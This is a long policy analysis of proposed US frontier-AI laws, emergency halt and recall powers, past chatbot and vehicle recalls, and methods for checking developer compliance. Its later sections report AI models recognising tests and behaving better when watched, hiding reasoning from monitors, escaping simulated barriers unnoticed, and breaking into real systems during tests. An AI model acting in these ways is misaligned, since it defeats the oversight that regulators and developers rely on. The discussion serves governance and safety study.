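The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could use the bill's most drastic power, the emergency halt order, almost immediately, but most of the milder measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5. At that pace, a developer could replace its leading model three times before the standards applied. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory suggests that a regulator with so few milder powers will have trouble making companies believe its threats over anything less than an emergency. Congress could fix this by letting Commerce impose temporary conditions from the start, such as a limit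 on session length.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the bill as a way to stop companies from writing their own rules. Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, says developers should show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Of the three current bills, only this one has sponsors from both parties.

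### Verifiers in place of standards

The FRONTIER Act relies on outside verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft would use transparency and independent verification instead of government approval before deployment. Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

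According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, permitted uses and risks, and to tell Commerce about serious safety incidents. Commerce would have licensed and supervised the verifiers. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could have sought up to $1 million per violation per day.

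A developer might pay that penalty for months while putting off an expensive fix. If its model earned $20 million a day, the maximum for one continuing violation would be 5% of the model's sales. In that case, the power to block the model would matter more than the fine.

Supporters like verifiers because verifiers can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backed the July bill, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve the tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier. Federal licensing reduces this risk because a careless verifier can lose its licence and therefore its business.

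Without binding standards, a verifier may have to accept a developer's own view of what level of safety is sufficient. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, sets the standards. The SAFE AI Act would give the government that role, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not.

### Emergency halts and how long they last

An emergency order lets officials act on a danger that the tests missed. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, such an order would have lapsed within 90 days unless the government renewed it. A developer would have more reason to fix the fault under a rule like California's for driverless cars, which keeps a restriction in place until the company has dealt with the problem.

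In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but only in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The bill would also help with milder measures, because developers would have to be able to "throttle" or "suspend" their models as well as shut them down (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). A developer that can slow a model down gives officials an alternative to turning it off. Anthropic had no such alternative in June, when it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

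### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026)). Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

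The draft disappointed safety advocates partly because Anthropic had called in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Calvin points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge who had just decided whether a catastrophe was imminent would probably consider that harm anyway, but a developer's lawyers could rely heavily on the omission.

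Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that the government never uses it when needed. He compared the proposal to the way courts deal with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the same for AI, with the government stopping the model first and the company challenging the order afterwards.

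A little algebra shows when that is sensible. Suppose a court needs t days to decide. A dangerous model does h of harm a day, a safe one brings b of benefit a day, and p is the chance that this model is dangerous. Stopping it during the case costs (1 − p) × b × t on average, and leaving it on sale costs p × h × t. Stopping it first is better if

p × h > (1 − p) × b.

If the daily harm from a dangerous model is 50 times the daily benefit of a safe one, officials should stop the model before deciding the case whenever p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above about 2%. If the harm and the benefit are equal, p must be above 50%. The length of the case doesn't change these thresholds, but a longer case increases the loss from stopping a safe model or leaving a dangerous one running.

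The calculation assumes that officials are honest about p. If they sometimes use emergency orders to punish a company they dislike, the average order will involve a less dangerous model, and the case for stopping a model before a court rules weakens. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after June. One compromise would be to let officials stop a model immediately but have the order lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge extends it. The court could then still check abuse, and the public wouldn't have to wait for its decision to be protected.

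Another problem is how large the danger must be. Cimino said the draft took its threshold from California law, where it helps define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for. A company can plan for a disaster years ahead, but under Anthropic's draft a judge could act only if the disaster were imminent. The attacks on Hugging Face and the other companies would probably not have met the threshold, because nobody reported deaths or anything close to $1 billion in damage. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

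Commerce might also struggle to gather the evidence. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. These evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators, even later. But Hashim says the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the July FRONTIER bill. The draft would also leave export controls in place, so Commerce could still use them as it did in June.

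### What state laws allow now

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have already passed laws on frontier AI. Such laws mainly require developers to write, publish and carry out safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of the three appears to require approval before release or to let a state agency order a model off the market on its own authority.

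A state that wanted to stop a model would therefore probably have to ask a judge to act under more general law, such as public nuisance law. Nobody knows whether that would work against a frontier developer. Anthropic's draft would have ruled this out by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today.

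The state laws may also leave officials uninformed about near misses. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident with the one in June's federal draft. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside them unless it had also deceived its developer. The federal draft required no harm but left out deception, and a good federal law would cover both deception and incidents that cause no harm.

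The main dispute over earlier federal proposals was whether Congress should override these laws. In July, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in force. Cimino has said that Anthropic will rewrite its draft to make clearer that states can regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

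On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If the bills pass, developers could face a restriction in California before Congress has agreed on any power to impose one nationally.

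## What happens when an AI product is suspended or recalled

Several of the American proposals would let officials stop a model already in use. How much such an order achieves depends mainly on where the model runs and how many people rely on it.

### Four ways to take back a model

| Measure | Who carries it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the hosted service | The developer | Every customer loses the model, including those who were using it safely |
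| Return to an earlier version | The developer | The earlier version may have the same fault, or lack later security fixes |
| Disable one feature | The developer | Users may find another way to get the same result |
| Block access at the network | Internet providers, on the government's orders | Users disguise their location |

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but stopping a model that works alone for days can be messier. If a developer obeys an order to stop while its agent is halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new system, the company may end up with some records in each system and no list of what is missing. An order could let running tasks finish under supervision, unless the danger comes from those tasks. If the tasks must stop immediately, the order should at least require the developer to record where each one stopped.

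Disabling one feature does less damage than suspending the whole product. Waymo restricted only its robotaxis' freeway driving while it worked on a fix for their trouble with construction zones, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

A government can order a network block without the developer's help, but a chatbot built into a larger app is hard to block without blocking the rest of the app.

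### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer can't cut off access or force an update. The user can also copy the weights, retrain the model and publish the result under another name. The developer usually doesn't know who has a copy.

When a model's weights are to be published, a power to withdraw it later is a poor substitute for a power to examine it first. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a faulty model would do 10 units of harm a month for three years, and officials discover the fault after three months. If the developer hosts the model, switching it off prevents 330 of the 360 units. If the weights are public and deleting the official files reduces later use by a fifth, the recall prevents only 66. Refusing to allow publication would have prevented all 360.

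Officials would still have some influence. The largest open models need more chips than most people own, so many users run them through cloud companies, which a regulator can order to stop offering a withdrawn model. This works better against ordinary businesses than against a criminal group with its own hardware, so it does less to prevent deliberate misuse.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The order temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot there without processing such data, and it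 blocked Italian users itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The Garante then listed nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April to get its service back:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models
- show that notice to users before they registered or returned
- let people who had never used ChatGPT object to its use of their data
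- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to that training
- ask users their age.

The other two had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign by 15 May and start introducing a proper age verification system by 30 September.

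On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had completed the first seven of the nine measures, and ChatGPT returned after a suspension of about four weeks. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* describes a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let people refuse the use of their personal data in training. Anyone could check that these existed. But the age check relied on the date of birth a user typed in, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements. None of the nine measures dealt with the bug that had started the case, and OpenAI presumably fixed that bug on its own.

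OpenAI had more trouble satisfying the Garante after ChatGPT returned to service. The order required OpenAI to agree the contents of its information campaign with the Garante first, but the company arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and placed notices in two papers without doing so. The Garante objected strongly, and it found OpenAI's later plans for newspapers and television below expectations, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI chose an outside company to verify ages and told the Garante the day before the September deadline. A regulator in the same position should require the company to complete the measures the regulator cares about most before the service returns.

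In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including OpenAI's failure to run the campaign the Garante had ordered. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, holding that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland's regulator, which had become the lead authority in February 2024 when it recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). The suspension led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, but the legal dispute behind it was still unresolved three years later.

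### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante used the same article of the GDPR against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. The two companies behind it had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called their reply "entirely unsatisfactory", immediately restricted their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes this restriction as definitive, whereas the one on ChatGPT had been provisional.

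In *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, Romano attributes the order to DeepSeek's lack of openness about how it handled personal data. OpenAI had responded to similar concerns by offering changes, but the DeepSeek companies did not accept that they had anything to fix, so the Garante had no new safeguards to check.

The two developers also had different amounts to lose. OpenAI had started selling subscriptions in February 2023 and set up its Irish subsidiary less than a week before the Garante's first order. A company building a European business needs good relations with European regulators, while one that denies having any business in a country may care much less about an order there. The regulator will also have trouble collecting a fine from it.

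DeepSeek's model is also open-source, so an Italian company could run a copy on its own computers. This might even help with the Garante's concern, because such a copy need not send anyone's data to China. But if the concern had been that the model helped people make weapons, those copies would have defeated the purpose of the order.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of women and children. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). RSIS (2026) describes this as the first time any state had intervened directly against Grok.

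Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok by about 25 January, after X agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026). Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would also restore access. An official said access was returning "conditionally" after X made a written commitment (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). X said it had strengthened its technical safeguards, limited certain features, tightened its internal policies and prepared incident-response procedures (MLex, *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge*, 2026).

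These promises don't show whether the problem was fixed. The Indonesian government said it would keep monitoring Grok (Bloomberg's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk's Grok to resume service after ban* (2026)), and Malaysia's regulator promised the same. Officials could have measured this fault before they lifted the blocks. They could have used photographs of consenting adults to try a few hundred of the requests that had worked in early January, published the share that Grok refused, and repeated the test every month.

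A national block also protects fewer people than it seems to. A block in Indonesia makes it harder for people there to create such pictures, but someone in another country can still use a photograph of an Indonesian woman to make one. To protect her, X has to change the product everywhere.

### Tesla's recall by software update

A recall is easier to order when the company can carry it out remotely. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant supervision. Tesla sent the fix as a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a garage.

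NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives how long the danger was visible in 109 of those 211 crashes. In 59 of the 109, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds' warning. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

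Tesla's recall update enlarged the warnings, checked drivers' attention more strictly in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week if drivers repeatedly ignored the warnings. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

In the model of threats, a remote fix lowers both the developer's cost of complying, C, and the regulator's cost of acting, K. Tesla avoided two million garage appointments, and NHTSA did not have to take a popular feature away from drivers. Tesla filed the recall 57 days after NHTSA began presenting its concerns, although the agency's investigation had started in 2021.

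When a fix is this cheap, however, both sides may be tempted to accept one that is too weak. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, having identified 20 crashes in cars that already had it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) set out several other concerns:

- With the camera that watches the driver covered, testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
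- Drivers had to choose to switch on one part of the fix, and could switch it off again, even while driving.
- Tesla had released other updates for related problems, such as skidding on wet roads, without including them in the recall.

NHTSA could not tell from twenty crashes among two million cars whether the recall had reduced the crash rate. It also needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures. The test with the covered camera is more worrying, because it suggests that part of the remedy made no difference when a driver was trying to avoid supervision.

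Waymo issued a software recall after its cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. It finished updating its whole fleet on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall more than three weeks later. It believed the update was enough and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents that happened in Austin in January 2026.

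In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix too, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The number of incidents after the update may partly reflect a longer period and closer attention from schools, but the update clearly had not eliminated the fault. A temporary suspension around Austin's schools would have protected children while someone other than Waymo tested the update.

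A company can also use updates to avoid a recall. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets a parked car drive itself to its owner, and found 159 incidents, none of which injured anyone. Tesla issued six updates during the investigation, and NHTSA closed it in April 2026 without a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. That seems sensible when the damage is limited to dented cars and broken parking gates. An update would be less reassuring if a model had hacked into a hospital, because the updated model could pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody tested.

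### Why withdrawal gets harder with time

As businesses build products on a model, train staff to use it and stop maintaining whatever they used before, the cost of withdrawing it, K, rises. Meanwhile, the benefit of withdrawing it, B, may fall, because a model close to being obsolete has less time left to do harm.

Suppose a model does 10 units of harm a month and will be obsolete in two years. Withdrawing it at launch would itself do 20 units of harm. That figure rises by 15 a month as customers come to depend on the model, or by only 5 a month if they have a good substitute. These figures are invented, and they leave out any effect on the regulator's reputation.

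| Months after launch | Harm that withdrawal would prevent | Cost without a substitute | Cost with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 180 | 110 | 50 |
| 12 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| 18 | 60 | 290 | 110 |

If there were no substitute for the model, the regulator would withdraw it only in the first nine months or so, and a developer that knew this could stall until that period ended. A good substitute would extend the period to nearly fifteen months. The threat of withdrawal would last even longer if the harm also grew with the number of users.

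The few real cases fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it. The Garante suspended ChatGPT four months after its launch. It restricted DeepSeek after people had downloaded it millions of times within days, according to the Garante (2026). The US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. By contrast, NHTSA let drivers keep Autopilot, which had been on the road for years. However, a driver who loses Autopilot can still drive, so the ease of updating the software explains NHTSA's choice at least as well as dependence does.

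Dependence can also form quickly. A customer sued over the loss of Fable 5 11 days after the shutdown. That customer may have depended more on Anthropic's models in general than on one that had been on sale for three days. Withdrawing one version should be manageable if the previous one is still running, because businesses already have to move to a new model every few months. Shutting down everything a developer sells would be far more disruptive, so a regulator's threat to do so is harder to believe.

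Substitutes for a suspended product have limits. The previous version may have the same fault, especially if the developer trained both in the same way. A rival may not have enough chips to take on millions of new users in a day, and a bank may need weeks to test a replacement before trusting it with customers' money. Switching may also achieve little if the rival's model is just as dangerous.

A regulator can limit the disruption and expense of a withdrawal by preparing for it at launch. It could require the developer to keep the previous version available for six months and to practise moving a sample of customers back to it. Large customers in critical industries could run their own drills. The drills would also help officials estimate the disruption and expense without relying on the developer, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

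## How to check that a developer is meeting its conditions

A penalty for breaking a condition does little to deter a developer if officials are unlikely to notice the breach. In the first example of the threat model, the developer paid 100 for a fix because refusing would almost certainly bring a restriction that cost it 150. If officials noticed only half of such refusals, the expected loss from refusing would fall to 75, less than the fix cost, and the developer would not fix the fault.

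### What would prove a breach

The evidence needed to prove a breach depends on the condition, and so does who can see that evidence. The table applies when the developer hosts the model on its own servers.

| Subject of the condition | Proof of a breach | What an outsider can see | What only the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | It fails more often than the condition allows | Its answers to the outsider's own prompts | What it does for other customers and inside the company |
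| Which model customers get | An unapproved version answers a customer | The text of the answers | The weights, settings and hidden instructions |
| Who has access | Someone outside the approved group uses the model | Whether the developer accepts a test application | The customer list and login records |
| How the developer secures the weights | A required control is missing, or someone copies the weights | Almost nothing until a thief uses or publishes them | Staff permissions, network design and access records |
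| Whether the developer reports incidents | An incident is missing from its reports | Harm that victims notice and make public | Near misses, and break-ins that the victims never noticed |

Officials can test a limit on access by applying for an account in the name of an invented company or by trying to buy access from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to well-known models but may not supply the model they advertise. If one of these services does supply the approved model, that would suggest that a vetted customer is reselling it.

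Security is much harder to check from outside. A regulator could hire people to try to steal a dummy file that the developer protects the same way it protects the model weights, but it would need the developer's help to set up the test. Missing incident reports are even harder to detect, because officials may not know that an incident occurred.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Behaviour is the easiest of these subjects to test, and simple arithmetic shows how much testing a claim needs. If a model fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

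(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, officials can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The prices in this table are hypothetical.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Short questions at 1 cent each | Week-long runs at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | $3 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | $30 | $10 million |
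| 1 in a million | About 3 million | $30,000 | $10 billion |

A test needs more runs if it allows for one unlucky failure. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the condition on week-long sessions needed 473 runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, rather than the 300 that would be enough with no failures.

Someone also has to judge the results. A person checking one short answer a minute would need 50,000 hours to check 3 million, so in practice another AI model would do most of the marking. If that model missed a tenth of the failures, the true upper bound would be about 11% higher than the formula gives.

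Even a very low failure rate may be too high for a popular model. A model that fails once in a million requests and answers a billion a day will fail about a thousand times a day.

### Why a clean result can mislead

The formula assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what people will ask. Attackers instead look for a prompt that works and reuse it, so a model could refuse 3,000 ordinary requests for malware and still comply whenever someone used a particular trick. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could still be bypassed in some way, but the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The time experts need to find a bypass may be a more useful measure of safeguards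 against misuse than a failure rate.

A result also applies only to the version that officials tested. A developer may retrain the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or loosen its filters, and any of these changes could raise the failure rate. A test made of short questions is easy to repeat after every update, but 473 week-long runs take far more resources, so the condition has to specify which changes require a new test.

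The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 300 of 3,000 trials would then measure its ordinary behaviour, and the real upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Officials could not tell this from the results. They can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real customers' tasks and running them through ordinary accounts.

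### Comparing a deployed model with the approved one

Tests of an approved model are of little use if customers get a different one. A developer or a company that hosts its model might switch to a version that is cheaper to run. *One Token Is Enough* (Gao et al., 2026) compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the published weights and found a statistical mismatch for 11. The comparison does not show why, but some hosts may have compressed the weights to cut costs, which can change a model's behaviour without anyone intending to deceive customers.

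Very different models are fairly easy to tell apart. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. But it also cites Cai and colleagues, who concluded that tests based on software alone are unreliable for detecting subtle model substitutions.

A more sensitive test compares the deployed service with a trusted copy of the approved model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking the service's answers against the trusted copy's answers to the same prompts. If both come from the same model, a service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so clustering at some ranks suggests that something has changed. The test detected compressed models, harmful retraining and complete substitutions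 better than earlier methods did with the same number of queries. Its prompts also look like ordinary use, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to spot the test and switch back to the approved model.

A provider might divert only some requests from the approved model to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects this by looking for answers that the approved model would have been very unlikely to give. A substitute model adds a few of these, whereas honest changes of settings, such as allowing more randomness, tend to shift all the answers a little. In trials on real services, the method detected substitution with few queries even when it was rare, while controlling the rate of false alarms.

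These methods need little computing and work on frontier models, but the more sensitive ones need the approved version of the model for comparison. If the model is closed, the regulator would have to hold a copy of its weights, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. Alternatively, the developer could keep the approved version at its own site, on a sealed machine that only officials can operate.

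### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

With hardware attestation, a chip records a short fingerprint of the software and weights loaded onto it and signs the record with a built-in secret key. Officials compare the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Attestation should require far less extra computing than a mathematical proof because the chip otherwise does its normal work. But officials have to trust the chip's maker, and the developer physically holds the machines and may find a way to tamper with them. A signed record from one group of chips also doesn't show that every customer's request went to those chips.

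A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the committed model produced that answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

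Until recently, systems for provable inference were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about two months. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a faster system, zkLLM, on a model of the same size. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses around 17 billion of them for each token (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

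| System | Size of model | Speed of proving | Computing compared with running the model normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 341 times |
| FlashProve | About 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times |

The two measurements used different equipment, so they show only roughly how much the method has improved. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds, and the proof is about 19 megabytes.

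Proving that every answer came from the approved model would still take far too much computation for a busy service, but a regulator needs proofs for only a sample. If 1% of answers came from an unapproved model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Proving 300 answers of about 1,000 tokens each would take 47 minutes on one chip at FlashProve's speed. The developer could not produce a valid proof for an answer from an unapproved model.

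Spot checks of this kind require the developer to prove an answer after a customer has received it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that existing proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers from the version customers use. Song's method leaves the service unchanged and wrongly rejected none of the nearly four million pieces of computation used to calibrate it on five models. *Sable* (2026) instead defines the model's calculation down to the last bit, but its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's.

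Some methods are faster but give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces some of the usual cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how differently two models behave internally. In its comparison, recording a commitment to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a computation. The weaker guarantee might be good enough for catching a provider that cheats to save money, but less so for catching one willing to spend heavily on deceiving a regulator.

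These proofs now work on a very large model, though no frontier developer uses them for its customers. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other lab. Pogorelec adds that the team does not promise that its paper, formally checked protocol and working code all match. A valid proof shows which model answered, but not whether that model is safe or whether the developer is running a different one internally.

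### Searching the developer's logs

Searchable logs can show what a model did for other customers or inside the company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth break-in there.

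The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 85 years of full-time work, so inspecting logs at this scale depends on AI.

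The fourth incident was found because Anthropic was preparing to show its files to someone else, which is a good reason to require developers to show theirs. The larger search is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to measure how many it would miss. Officials could plant 50 fake incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds. They should also worry about relying on a developer's model to judge the behavior of closely related models.

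A developer could also edit its logs before an inspection. If it sent the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs at midnight, the regulator could detect any later change, but not activity that the developer never recorded.

### Monitoring is becoming less reliable

Many conditions would require the developer to monitor its model continuously, usually by having a second AI model review the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI found in December 2026 that this is getting harder. Its researchers tracked the properties that make monitoring work while testing frontier models before release, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

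AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to. In tests, they were more likely than earlier models to escape weak simulated barriers without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The researchers had instructed the models to do these things and had switched off safeguards in some tests, so the results don't show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful.

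A developer could meet a condition to monitor every long session even as its monitor caught less and less. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The condition should set a minimum detection rate and require a new test whenever the developer changes the model or the monitor.

### Inspectors inside the company

People working inside a developer can check things that outside tests can't, such as who is able to copy the model's weights. Bank regulators already place staff in large banks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that precedent when he committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff began receiving such access in October, along with company computers and desks.

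METR's reviews from that autumn show how much a review depends on the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report and written under older terms that let the company veto publication. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could judge Anthropic's argument but could not independently check whether the facts behind it were complete.

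In November METR published work based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If a regulator had attached a duty to that threshold, even inspectors with good access might have been unable to prove a breach.

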